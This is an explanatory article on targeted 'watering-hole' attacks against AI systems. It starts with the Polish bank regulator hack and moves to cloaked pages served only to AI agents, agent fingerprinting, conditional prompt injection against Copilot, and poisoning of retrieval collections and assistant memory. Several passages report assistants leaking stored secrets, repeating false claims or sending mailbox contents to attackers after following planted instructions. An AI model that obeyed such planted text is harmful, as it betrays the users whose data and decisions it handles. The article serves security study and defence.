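# Watering-hole attacks on AI systems: attacks that act only for chosen users, networks or sites

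## What is a watering-hole attack, and where could one strike an AI system?

A watering-hole attack breaks into computers through a place that the intended victims already visit, usually a website. The attackers work out which sites the staff of a bank or a ministry use, break into one of them, and leave a trap there, without contacting the victims as they would in phishing. RSA, an American security company, named the method in 2012 after predators that wait for prey where it comes to drink. Many of these traps act only against chosen visitors and do nothing to the rest.

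AI systems now visit such places too. To answer one question, an assistant may read several web pages, open a shared document and send its requests through an intermediary company to a model that somebody else trained. At any of these points, attackers could set a trap that acts only for chosen targets. A well-documented case that involved no AI is the easiest way to see how such a trap selects its targets.

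### The Polish regulator's website, 2016–2017

The Komisja Nadzoru Finansowego (KNF) supervises Poland's banks, so bank employees had ordinary reasons to read its website. Attackers altered the site, and the FBI affidavit in the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, estimates that the malicious change was in place from 5 October 2016 to 2 February 2017. The attack is usually dated to 2017 because the banks noticed it that year.

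The attackers made a small change to the site, and BadCyber's *Several Polish banks hacked, information stolen by unknown attackers*, an early public account, printed the code. They had altered one of the site's own script files, which visitors' browsers loaded along with the page, so that it opened a frame (a page within the page) far outside the visible part of the screen. Through this frame the browser fetched content from a second website, a legitimate one that the attackers had also hacked. That site held an exploit kit, a package of code that tries known flaws in a browser and its add-ons to install a program. WeLiveSecurity's *Demystifying targeted malware used Polish banks* (2017) describes the same sequence, in which a trusted site redirects the browser to a landing page that attacks it.

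Most visitors came to no harm because the attackers had set the kit to infect only those from about 150 IP addresses, according to Symantec's *Attackers target dozens of global banks with new malware* (2017). An IP address is a number that identifies the network connection a request comes from. Companies often hold fixed blocks of these numbers, so an address can reveal a visitor's employer. The 150 addresses belonged to 104 organisations in 31 countries. The vast majority were banks, and a few were telecoms and internet firms.

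CybelAngel's *Major Cyber Attack Targets the Polish Banking Industry* breaks the list down further: 19 organisations in Poland, 15 in the United States, nine in Mexico, seven in the United Kingdom and six in Chile. More than four fifths of the targets on the Polish regulator's site were foreign, probably because the attackers used the same kit in several traps. WeLiveSecurity found that the Mexican banking regulator's site had served identical redirects, and Paganini (2017), in *Watering hole attacks on Polish Banks Linked to Lazarus Group*, quotes the security company BAE Systems on a third trap, at a state-owned bank in Uruguay.

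Symantec and the FBI agree that the attack acted only on listed visitors, but they disagree about where the check took place. Symantec puts the address list in the exploit kit, on the second website. According to the FBI affidavit, the check ran on the regulator's own site, which would have redirected only listed visitors. If Symantec is right, every visitor's browser received the hidden frame, and a careful outsider could have found it. If the FBI is right, an outsider would have received a clean page. BadCyber reports that PassiveTotal, a commercial database of web and domain records, showed the foreign link on the KNF site from 7 October onwards. That fits Symantec's version somewhat better, since an outside crawler would presumably not have been on the list, but it does not settle the question.

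Kaspersky Lab's *Lazarus Under the Hood* reconstructs a visit by one user on the target list from the disk of an infected machine. On 10 January 2017 an employee opened a page in the banking-sector part of the KNF site with Internet Explorer. The script loaded, the browser contacted the second site, and the attack page crashed the browser, leaving a record on the disk. The attackers used only known flaws. In one case, the victim's copy of Adobe Flash Player dated from December 2015. Its automatic updater had been running regularly but failing, apparently because it could not get through the company's proxy server. A working updater would have stopped the attack. Once inside, the intruders moved from the first infected machines to a backup server and tried to reach the mail server.

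The campaign came to light only when a Polish bank found strange malware on a few workstations and shared its technical traces, which led other banks to search their own logs. BadCyber counted "at least a few" infected banks among Poland's twenty-odd commercial ones. Symantec's products had already blocked 27 attempts by the same kit (14 in Mexico, 11 in Uruguay and two in Poland), but this had not exposed the campaign. Some victims found large outgoing transfers of encrypted data but could not tell what they contained. Symantec found no evidence of stolen money. The KNF shut down its whole network to secure evidence.

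Who carried out the attack is less certain than how it worked. In March 2017, Symantec said there was a "reasonable possibility" that the attackers had links to Lazarus, a hacking group associated with North Korea. A year later, the FBI made the link more firmly in a criminal complaint, citing malware from a Polish bank's network and shared North Korean IP addresses. The complaint was an allegation that no court had yet tested.

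### Place, trigger and payload

An attack of this kind has three parts. The place is whatever the victims choose to visit, here the regulator's website. The trigger is the condition that decides whether the attack acts, here the list of addresses. The payload is what the attack then does, here installing a program that gave the intruders remote control. The parts are largely independent. The attackers could have changed the list and kept the place and the payload, and in the Mexican and Uruguayan traps they changed the place and kept the payload.

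Place and trigger both select victims, and attackers can rely more on one than the other. RSA coined the term "watering hole" for a campaign it called VOHO, which relied mostly on place. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that the hacked sites included those of a Massachusetts bank, a county government, the National Democratic Institute and Radio Free Europe, each of which attracts a particular audience. VOHO's trigger was crude, checking only whether the visitor ran Windows and a certain version of Internet Explorer, according to *Catching Predators at Watering Holes*, a 2016 study by Alrwais, Yuan and colleagues. With so broad a trigger, the hacked sites redirected 32,160 computers at 731 organisations by RSA's count, and 3,934 of those computers downloaded the exploit files. The Polish list was far narrower, selecting visitors by organisation rather than by software.

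A trigger can also be a series of tests. Trend Micro's *RATANKBA*, on the same campaign as the Polish case, describes an injected script that first fingerprinted the browser, identifying the visitor's software from its technical traits. The first piece of malware then surveyed the machine and looked for particular IP ranges, and the attackers delivered the final payload only to targets that interested them. The payload doesn't have to be malware. Alrwais and colleagues found a Chinese-language NGO's site where hidden code installed nothing but collected visitors' names and email addresses through flaws in other websites, such as Baidu.

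Attacks with narrow triggers are hard to study, and few have been publicly reported. Alrwais and colleagues knew of 29 publicly reported watering holes when they wrote, and they found 17 more by examining over five years of traffic from 61,000 websites. One of the 17 served its payload to visitors from a computing centre in San Diego but not to visitors at a university. Attackers still use the method. Kaspersky reported in 2025 that Lazarus had filtered the visitors to South Korean media sites and redirected only those of interest. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, describes a first compromised organisation and five more compromises that may have followed from it.

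### Four places for a trigger in an AI system

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can browse, run commands or send messages. Its context is all the text the model receives for one answer: the user's question, hidden instructions from the company that runs the product, details about the user, and any pages or files the agent has fetched. The model has no other information about its situation. Because all of this arrives in the same stream of text, an attacker can use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model will read. The model may then follow those instructions as if its user had written them.

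A backdoor in an AI model is behaviour that someone has trained or built into the model and that appears only when a trigger is present. In security reports on ordinary malware, including those on the Polish case, the word means a program that lets an intruder back into a machine. A router, also called a relay, is a service that passes requests and answers between a user's software and a model provider. Companies use routers to reach several providers through one account. An ordinary router has to read requests to forward them, so it can see their content even if they are encrypted on the way to it.

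An attacker can put a trigger in any of four places, and it can test only the information available there. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Place | Information a trigger can use | Information normally missing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Network address, the browser or agent software that the request names, language settings, timing, any login | The user's question and the rest of the context, unless the agent sends parts of them to the site | A trade association's hacked site serves an altered page only to requests from one bank's network |
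| Planted text, in a shared document, email or code project | Whatever else stands in the context when the model reads it, such as a name, an employer or a type of project | Network address and account, unless some software writes them into the context | A comment in a shared file applies only to assistants working for a named supplier |
| Router | Account or access key, the caller's network address, the full text of requests and answers | What the user's software does with an answer, until a later request reports it | A relay alters answers for one customer's account and passes all others through untouched |
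| Model weights | The context only | Network address and account, unless some software writes them into the context | A coding model writes weaker code when the project files mention a particular company |

The places in the table differ in whether they can select targets by network address. The Polish trigger, a list of IP addresses, would work on a website or in a router, because both receive the network address with every request. It would not work on its own in planted text or a model backdoor, because a model with the same weights gives the same responses to the same context wherever it runs. Planted text or a backdoor can act on a condition such as "only inside this bank's network" only if some software puts the address, or the bank's internet domain, into the context.

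Software includes identifying details in a model's input more often than one might expect. A company's hidden instructions to its assistant may begin with the company's name. An email signature contains a domain, and a folder path may contain a user name or project title. When an agent runs a command to inspect its machine, it gets the output back as text, possibly including the network address. An attacker who plants text or trains a backdoor therefore doesn't need the IP address if a name is enough to identify the target. But the attack depends on which details the victim's software includes, and an outsider often has to guess.

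A website also can't always tell which organisation a visitor belongs to. Some AI products fetch pages from the vendor's own servers, so the website sees the vendor's network address whether the user is a bank or a schoolchild. Other agents run on the employee's computer and browse from the company's network. The attackers in the Polish case could have used their list almost unchanged against these agents, but a product that fetched pages through its vendor would have hidden the bank's address. Cloaking, which means serving different versions of a page to different kinds of visitor, works against both kinds of product if the attackers only want to know whether the visitor is an AI agent.

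The triggers also differ in reliability. On a website or in a router, the trigger is ordinary program code that checks for an exact match between an address and a list. In planted text, the trigger is a sentence that the model has to apply correctly. The model may act for the wrong reader, miss the right one, or mention the strange instruction to the user. A trained backdoor is somewhere between the two, since its precision depends on the training. One other case is harder to classify. A provider, or someone who has broken into one, could keep two versions of a model and give the altered one to a single customer. The harmful behaviour would be in the weights, but the trigger would be like a router's because the serving software would select the victim by account.

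Watering-hole attacks on AI systems differ from conventional ones more in the payload than in the trigger. The attackers in the Polish case needed an outdated plug-in on the victim's machine, and a current version of Flash would have stopped them. Instructions hidden in a page or document can work without such a flaw, provided the model follows them and the agent has enough access to do damage, such as permission to read a mailbox and send messages from it. A router needs even less, because it can change the answer on its way back to the user.

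### Attacks on all AI users and attacks on one organisation

Conditional attacks on AI systems fall into two groups. Some are triggered by membership of a large class, such as visitors that are AI agents or that use a particular vendor's product. Others are triggered by identity, such as visitors who work for a particular bank or hold a particular account. VOHO's check for a browser version belongs to the first group and the Polish address list to the second. A demonstration of the first kind is only partial evidence for the second. A website that can tell an AI agent from a human reader can treat agents differently, but to tell one company's agent from another's it needs further information, which it may or may not receive.

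The distinction also affects who can find the attack. Anyone who runs the same product can trigger an attack meant for all its users. But an attack meant for one organisation acts only from that organisation's network, account or context, so a researcher elsewhere is unlikely to see it without closely imitating these.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because where an attack is placed can limit who it affects even when its trigger does not. Suppose attackers alter a page in a supplier's documentation that only one manufacturer's purchasing agents ever read, and set it to act against any AI agent. The attack would still reach only that manufacturer, even though the trigger isn't limited to that company.

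## How can a website show AI agents a page that people never see?

A web server can return different pages from the same address, depending on the details of each request. Most sites do this innocently, for instance to send a French page to a browser set to French. Cloaking uses the same technique to deceive visitors. A script sorts each visitor into one of two groups, and the server returns the page meant for that group. Neither group sees any sign that another version exists.

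The server sends a cloaked page only to visitors that meet the trigger, so a person who checks the site in an ordinary browser won't find it, even in the source code. By contrast, text hidden within a page, such as white letters on a white background, reaches every visitor, and anyone who opens the source code can read it.

### From search spam to AI agents

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) recounts that search-engine spammers and phishers were cloaking pages long before AI agents existed. A search engine ranks pages by what its crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, finds on them. A spammer's server checks each request for the crawler's name and sends the crawler a page written to rank well, while people get a different one. Phishers show their fake login page to people on home connections and a harmless page to addresses that belong to security companies or data centres,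 so the site stays online longer.

Cloaking against AI agents resembles both search spam and phishing. The server sends a special page to a machine, as in search spam, but the page is harmful and security scanners get a clean one instead, as in phishing. In the attack Zychlinski describes, the server sends the harmful page only to visitors it strongly identifies as AI agents. People, known crawlers such as Google's, and any visitor the server can't identify all get the ordinary page.

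This default suits the attacker because missing an agent loses one victim, while showing the harmful page to a person or a scanner may expose the whole attack. The attack can still work if the script misses many agents, provided it rarely misidentifies a person or scanner as an agent.

### Why agents are easy to recognise

Many agents identify themselves to the sites they visit. OpenAI and other vendors publish details of how their crawlers and agents do this, so that site owners can admit or block them. Agents that run on a vendor's servers also connect from data centres, where few people browse. Software that automates an agent's browser often leaves traces that a site can detect. Copies of one agent product also resemble each other much more than people's computers do, because people own different machines and set them up differently.

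Agents that run on the user's own computer are harder to spot. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) point out in *FP-Agent* that many of them give the name of an ordinary browser and connect from a home network. The researchers built a test site and ran seven agents on it 1,000 times each, including OpenAI's Atlas browser and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. The browsers' technical traits helped only a little, because several agents shared the same ones. But typing, scrolling and mouse movements separated all seven agents from the students and from one another. Some agents, for example, jumped straight to a button without moving the pointer across the screen. The bot detection sold by Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, caught one of the seven agents.

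Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) also identified agents, but without watching their behaviour. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, they ran nine test servers between January and May 2026 and sent six AI agents to them. By combining traits of the network connection, the request and the browser, they could tell all six from people and from one another. Attempts to disguise an agent often made it more conspicuous. Their human baseline was weaker, because it came from the researchers' own machines, while Wang and colleagues had 56 volunteers with their own computers. This may be one reason they didn't need behaviour. Another may be that they had network data, while the classifier in *FP-Agent* used only browser traits and behaviour.

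Both teams wanted to help website owners control automated visitors. But an attacker who runs or has broken into a website receives the same information about its visitors as an honest owner would.

### Two demonstrations

Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, tested whether cloaking could make an agent reveal a secret. He set up an internal website with a page of programming documentation that a coding agent might look up during a task. The site showed people the documentation but showed agents a page that required them to authenticate first, using a secret value stored on the user's computer. Once an agent handed over the value, the site would supply the real documentation, so the user would see a finished task and no trace of the theft.

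He tried this on one coding tool, Cursor, using Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn. All three disclosed the secret, even though the page also explained how to retrieve it, which he thought made the request look even more suspicious.

The paper doesn't report how many times he ran each model, and it includes no test of Cursor on the same page without cloaking. That test would probably have given the same result, because a model receives only one version of the page and can't detect that other visitors got another. Cloaking hid the attack from people but didn't make the models more likely to comply. The experiment therefore combines two separate findings, that a server could recognise Cursor and that three models from 2025 complied with an odd request. A tool that asked for the user's approval before reading stored secrets might have stopped the attack with the same models.

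The altered page can mislead an AI agent with false information alone, without containing any instructions. *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), from SPLX, a company that sells security products for AI, describes two tests. In the first, SPLX made a website for an invented designer, Zerphina Quortane of Portland, Oregon. People saw an ordinary portfolio, but if the request named an AI product, the server sent a page that called her a "Notorious Product Saboteur" and listed made-up failures and ethical violations. Atlas and other AI tools repeated the false account, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity flagged it.

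In the second test, Atlas ranked five invented job applicants from their web pages. Four of the pages showed every visitor the same content. The fifth, Natalie Carter's, showed AI visitors grander job titles and extra claims of leadership. Atlas scored her 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When the researchers gave the same model the résumés that people would see, she scored 26 and came last.

The comparison is imperfect because the model read the first set from the web and the second from downloaded files. This probably mattered little, since the other four applicants got the same scores both times. A more serious limit is that SPLX reports only one ranking for each set, and a model's scores can vary between runs. The trigger was also very simple. It relied on the software name in the request, so it would miss an agent that gave an ordinary browser's name.

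In both companies' experiments, the researchers controlled the website and chose the agents. They didn't measure how often an agent would come across a cloaked page in ordinary use, and they didn't try to select a particular user.

### How a classifier reached 100% accuracy

A larger experiment tested only recognition, without an attack. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a website with seven pages of small tasks, such as filling in a form or finding a button that appears only when the pointer passes over a panel. They ran six agent frameworks through the site 30 times each, using AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three conventional crawlers made 30 visits each. The researchers trained a classifier on all the runs but one, tested it on the run they had left out, and repeated this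 for each run.

Request timing alone gave 85.7% accuracy, request headers (information a browser sends about itself) gave 82%, and details of the encrypted connection gave 76.7%. Behaviour on the pages gave 100%, but that figure covers only the six agents and the people, because the crawlers don't run the page scripts that record behaviour. Connection details and headers still identified the crawlers almost perfectly.

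Timing matters more for cloaking, because a server has to choose a page before the visitor has done anything on it, while behaviour builds up over a whole visit. After three requests, the classifier's F1 score, which combines how often its labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, was just over 60%. An attacker could wait until later in the visit to serve the harmful page, but an agent that reads one page and leaves would provide little behaviour to classify.

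However, that score comes from a harder task than most attackers face. The classifier had to name the exact agent, while an attacker who wants to harm any AI agent only needs to tell agents from people. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked nearly identical at the network level, and the classifier never correctly identified Gemini from connection details or headers alone.

The study's classifier recognised people from connection details with an F1 score of 0.97, but it may partly have learned to recognise the researchers' laptop, which all 30 people used. When Kang and colleagues removed traits that could identify a particular machine, the score fell to 0.84. An attacker's score could be lower still on the public web, where people use thousands of different devices.

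The 100% score also comes from one website, one set of instructions and one version of each agent. The researchers didn't test whether the classifier would still recognise a newer version left out of its training data, and they expect its performance to decline as agents change.

### From "an agent" to one company's agent

None of these experiments targeted particular organisations, as the attackers on the Polish regulator's site did when they selected 104 by address. Kang and colleagues could tell Skyvern from Claude, but they didn't try to tell one company's copy of Skyvern from another's. They acknowledge that their method couldn't distinguish two agents with identical systems and decision-making. Because agents are so uniform, a site can easily recognise them as a group but has difficulty telling their users apart.

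*Known By Their Actions* (2026) narrows the group somewhat by inferring which model drives an agent from what the agent does on a page. It warns that a site could then serve an injection only to visitors using that model, and that ordinary crawls and audits would be unlikely to find it. The site could also send that model confusing pages that run up its costs. This trigger would still select everyone who uses the model, possibly including many unrelated companies.

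*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes an attacker who tries to learn something private about an individual user from how the user's agent browses. The attacker places a link to a site they control on a page the agent will visit, then records which pages the agent requests on that site, in what order and how quickly. The attacker doesn't know the user's question beforehand and can't see the agent's traffic to other sites. If this worked well, it might show what the user was interested in, but many people share an interest, and it wouldn't reveal the user's employer.

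Fingerprinting doesn't normally give a website enough information to single out one organisation. If the agent runs inside the organisation's network, the network address may be enough. A login to a supplier's portal would identify the organisation directly, as would a link that the attacker sent only to its staff. The agent may also type the organisation's name into a search box.

Fingerprints might occasionally help single out a company too. Kang and colleagues found that agents listed their preferred encryption methods in different orders, which they attribute to the machines the agents ran on. A company with an unusual setup could conceivably stand out, though the study didn't test this. If a vendor's servers fetched the pages for all customers, they would hide the company's setup as well as its address.

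### Has anyone found cloaked injections on the public web?

No published study appears to have measured how many public websites show AI agents a harmful page that other visitors don't see. Several surveys from 2026 looked for indirect prompt injections in general, but the largest relied mainly on archived pages. An archive records only what a site sent to the archive's crawler, so it can't show what the site would have sent to another visitor.

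The most extensive search is reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The researchers checked 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases, using about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and added results from two services that scan the internet for servers. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 87% were invisible to human visitors, but this isn't evidence of cloaking, because the hidden text was part of what the server sent. The researchers say that Common Crawl would miss a site that served injections only to particular AI agents.

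A cruder site that sent an injection to every automated visitor would be in the archive but would look like any other page there. To identify it, someone would have to return as an ordinary visitor and compare the two versions. The researchers did something similar in January 2026, when they reloaded the pages that had carried injections in their main content. The injection was gone in 1,583 of 4,608 cases. Because the sites might have deleted it or might have been sending automated browsers a different page, the researchers checked by hand in a normal browser window. They recorded these cases as removed and did not report how many pages were cloaked.

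Google also searched Common Crawl and found mostly pranks, attempts at search promotion and efforts to keep AI agents away. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but remained unsophisticated. Forcepoint, a security company, did a separate search. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

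Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, based *Fooling AI Agents* on the company's monitoring of live sites. In December 2025 the team reported a scam advertisement with 24 separate injection attempts on one page, all meant to get an AI reviewer to approve the ad. The team describes delivery methods including invisible text, text in unusual parts of the code and text that a script assembles after the page loads, but doesn't mention serving different pages to different visitors.

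These findings are weak evidence that cloaked injections are rare. Most of the attackers found so far seem to be experimenting with simple methods, which makes widespread cloaking less likely. But an archive search would miss an injection that a careful attacker had cloaked well. A better search would use crawlers that imitate real agents, as Zychlinski proposed in 2025.

The low success rates in these surveys may not apply to cloaked pages either. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing real injections, small models followed up to 8% of them, and commercial closed models followed 0.6%. Models complied most often when they received plain text, without the code that would have shown that an instruction was hidden. A cloaked page doesn't need to hide its instructions, since no person will see it, and its author can make the request look like a normal part of the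 task. This may help explain why all three of Zychlinski's models complied, although he also designed his page for one specific kind of agent. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly.

### Honest reasons for sending agents a different page

Many sites treat AI visitors differently for reasons unrelated to attacks, most often because publishers don't want them there. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare figures from mid-2025 showing that Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every reader it sent to a site, while OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. In July 2025 Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default, and over the following months nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked conventional search crawlers. When an agent gets an error message where a person sees an article, the cause is usually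 a policy of this kind.

Some site owners mislead unwanted visitors instead of blocking them. Fayolle and colleagues explain that Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth tool sends suspected bots to AI-generated decoy pages to waste their time and computing power. Google found one site that tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A decoy is technically cloaking, because it gives machines false or useless content that people don't see. If a site wrongly classes an agent as a scraper, the agent could pass that content on to its user.

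Other differences are meant to help. A site may offer a simplified text version of its articles, without menus and scripts, that software can process more easily. The simplified version of Unit 42's article on injections opens with a directive to AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them. A scanner looking only for instructions to machines might well flag this directive. Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, about 4,100 were meant to protect personal data or copyright and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example by getting an AI to include a certain word in a form.

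Pages can also change just because the visitor is automated. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) compared visits by AI agents, ordinary crawlers and people, and found that agents encountered tracking activity that never appeared in the human visits. A tester who opens a page once with an agent and once by hand can therefore expect some differences even on a benign site.

To show that a difference between the two versions of a page is an attack, an investigator has to look at what changed. A request for a stored password or an instruction to send data to a stranger is strong evidence. Altered facts are harder to judge. In SPLX's hiring test, both versions of Natalie Carter's résumé were plausible and neither contained an instruction, so a recruiter who compared them would still have had to ask her former employers which was true.

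## How can planted text wait for one particular reader?

An attacker who plants text in an email or a shared document can write the trigger into the text, for example as a sentence limiting the instructions to one named person. Everyone receives the same text, because the attacker doesn't control a server that sorts readers, as a cloaked page requires. Each reader's AI assistant evaluates the condition when it reads the text, and then acts on the instructions or ignores them. Security researchers call this conditional prompt injection.

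Targeting one reader became practical as software companies began to put the user's name, email address and sometimes role into the assistant's context. An assistant that drafts emails, for example, is more useful if it knows whose name to sign. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) lists three things a condition in planted text may concern: the user's identity, the user's request and the state of the system.

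### One email, three readers

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested such conditions on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. *Who Am I?*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes an email containing a biography of Albert Einstein and a separate instruction for each of three recipients, identified by name. He did not try to hide the instructions. Copilot had access to its user's name, job title and manager. On a video call, each recipient asked Copilot to analyse the email in their own inbox.

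Copilot greeted Rehberger as "Copirate" and offered to help. It told the second reader that the message was not for them and denied access. For the third, it summarised the biography but replaced the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology with the University of Washington. The third result is the most useful to an attacker because a false detail in an otherwise normal summary is easy to miss. In this case, though, Copilot introduced the summary with a long explanation of its task.

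The post reports one result per reader, so it gives no success rate. The email also had an instruction for everyone who received it. Testing a fourth recipient, whom the email didn't mention, would have shown whether Copilot could ignore instructions meant for other people, which a targeted attack requires. Rehberger reported the technique to Microsoft, which replied that it did not need an immediate fix.

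The payloads in that test were harmless, but Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, also from 2024, describes a theft, and an attacker could have added the same kind of condition to it. Instructions in an email made Copilot search the user's mailbox for other messages, such as one containing login codes. Copilot then hid the contents of those messages in a link, using characters that the user couldn't see. When the user clicked the link, the contents went to the attacker's server.

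In January 2024, Microsoft closed Rehberger's first report, which covered only the invisible characters, as low severity. It opened a case in February after he demonstrated a data theft from start to finish. By July his exploits no longer worked, and Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links. Microsoft did not explain its fix. The change Rehberger could observe closed one route by which data left Copilot, but he noted that prompt injection was still possible, so Copilot could still follow an instruction meant for one reader.

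### A trigger in the user's reply

Rehberger studied Copilot again in late 2025 and presented the results in 2026, in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. By then, Microsoft had given Copilot a long-term memory, on by default, that carries information from one conversation to the next.

Rehberger again used a biography of Einstein, this time in a document. Copilot summarised it normally and asked whether the information had been helpful. If the user answered yes or no, Copilot followed a planted instruction to save a new rule in its memory. In later conversations, whenever the user pasted in a password or code, the rule made Copilot display a small web page that sent the secret to his server.

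This attack had two triggers, the reply and then the password, and neither depended on who the reader was. Rehberger said that waiting for a reply made the attack more reliable. Such delays can sometimes get past controls that check whether the user intended an action.

Microsoft reported that it had fixed the memory flaw in December 2025 and the leak through the displayed page on 5 March 2026. Rehberger thinks Microsoft probably fixed the memory flaw by training the model to resist such instructions and blocking suspicious content. None of the fixes he describes removes the user's name from the context, and he does not report repeating the 2024 test with named readers, so it is unclear how well Copilot would now resist a condition based on identity.

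### When the question is the trigger

An attacker can also use planted text to target users by what they ask. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer from a collection too large to fit in the model's context, such as a company's files. Software divides the collection into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question and gives the model only the few passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. An attacker can write a passage whose embedding is close only to those of questions on a chosen subject, so the model never receives it for other questions.

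In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) built such passages around words that people type anyway, like brand and celebrity names. They added one poisoned document to a public collection of more than eight million passages, from which the system retrieved five for each question. They tested each trigger word on 25 questions that naturally contained it and repeated every experiment three times.

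In the main tests, the system failed to retrieve the poisoned document for 0% to 10.7% of these questions, depending on the word. The four models tested followed a planted instruction to give a hostile opinion of Amazon, LeBron James or Xbox in 80% to 96% of cases, and never gave one without the attack. They followed a second instruction, to refuse to answer, in 67% to 100% of cases, but this result is less impressive because they declined to answer 7% to 57% of the questions even without the attack.

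Phantom's attacker needs to get only one document into the collection, perhaps by emailing it to the victim, and doesn't need to know what else is there. But in the main experiments the attacker also had full access to copies of the retrieval software and the language model, and used them to refine the document's text. The attack also worked in tests on ChatRTX, an NVIDIA program that answers questions from files on the user's own computer, even though the attacker didn't know which retrieval software it used. ChatRTX disparaged Xbox in one test and output the emails it had retrieved in another.

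*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that requires more of the attacker. The researchers tested it on three agents: one drove a simulated car, one answered general questions and one managed health records. Each agent looked up past examples before acting. The researchers added a few false examples, such as 20 to the driving agent's 23,000, and used an algorithm to compose a phrase that would retrieve them. When a request contained the phrase, the agent retrieved only false examples in 81.2% of tests on average, and the attack achieved its final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6%. Accuracy on requests without the phrase fell by less than one percentage point.

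Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can add entries to the agent's memory or knowledge base and can study the software that produces the embeddings, although phrases composed for one program often worked on others. The phrase must also appear in the victim's request, which is harder to arrange. An algorithm composed it, so a user is unlikely to type it by chance, and the attacker would need some way to insert it. Phantom avoids this problem by using words that users already type.

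Neither experiment tried to single out an organisation. A question about Netflix reveals an interest that millions of people share. A confidential project name would be far more selective, since few people outside the company would ask about it. But the attacker would have to know the name and get a document into a collection that people at the company search.

### Instructions stored in memory

Memory poisoning means getting an assistant to save a false fact or a harmful instruction that affects later conversations. Deleting the original email or page afterward does not remove the effect. The saved text may also look more trustworthy than it did at first, because the assistant now treats it as stored information about its user.

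Companies already use the technique for advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported on links they had found in 60 days of email traffic. Many belonged to "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, which also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 real businesses, in fields including finance, health and law. Some of the businesses had probably created their buttons with a free software package that Microsoft traced.

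Every prompt that Microsoft published applied to anyone who clicked, and none was aimed at a particular person or organisation. Some were instructions to favour the company behind the prompt in future answers on a subject such as cryptocurrency, so their effect depended on the question and not on the user. The report's most alarming story, about a finance chief whose poisoned assistant recommends a supplier for a contract worth millions, is hypothetical. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and says that the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time.

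Unlike the planted texts described above, these links put the instruction in the box where users type their own requests, so a model trained to treat instructions in documents as untrusted may still follow it.

Researchers have measured success with documents and emails instead. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues used documents such as news articles, legal filings and code to plant false memories about the user. Their attacker couldn't open the assistant's memory or take part in later conversations. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 false memories intended to influence an agent's actions. The researchers also tested the whole sequence on several models, with a separate program managing the memory. The false memory changed the assistant's later behaviour as intended in 41% to 74% of those cases.

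The false memories in that study needed no explicit condition, because the memory system retrieved them when they seemed relevant. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) used an attack that had one. A message sent to a simulated email assistant made it save an instruction that took effect only when the user discussed finance, health, law, tax or identity documents. The assistant would then email the user's private details to the attacker.

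After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still succeeded in 80% to 100% of tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory, and in 15% to 85% on GPT-5-mini. To get these rates, Das and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the assistant's hidden instructions, tools and memory design, and used software to improve each email over as many as 40 rounds. The condition was a topic that almost any user might raise, so this attack wasn't aimed at one person either.

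Das and colleagues also tested restrictions on what enters the memory. Saving only the user's own words cut the attack's success rate on Gemini to 5–10%, but the assistant then often forgot advice it had given earlier. Stricter limits on what untrusted text could make the assistant do stopped the attack completely but broke ordinary tasks, such as replying to an email the assistant had just read.

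### How reliably does a model apply the condition?

A model applies a written condition less exactly than a server applies a list. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red that models usually, but not always, follow instructions.

An attack with a high average success rate can still be erratic. Das and colleagues ran one version 20 times, changing only the order of the harmless sessions between the poisoned email and the sensitive question. This version kept past conversations in the context instead of a separate memory. In 14 runs the attack succeeded every time, and in the other six its success rate was much lower. The attacker can't see or control the harmless sessions.

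Retrieval is more mechanical because software calculates which passages are closest in meaning, but it doesn't require an exact match. When Chen and colleagues reworded their trigger phrase, the agents still retrieved only poisoned examples in 66% to 88% of tests. This helps an attacker whose victims phrase things differently, but it also makes the targeting less precise.

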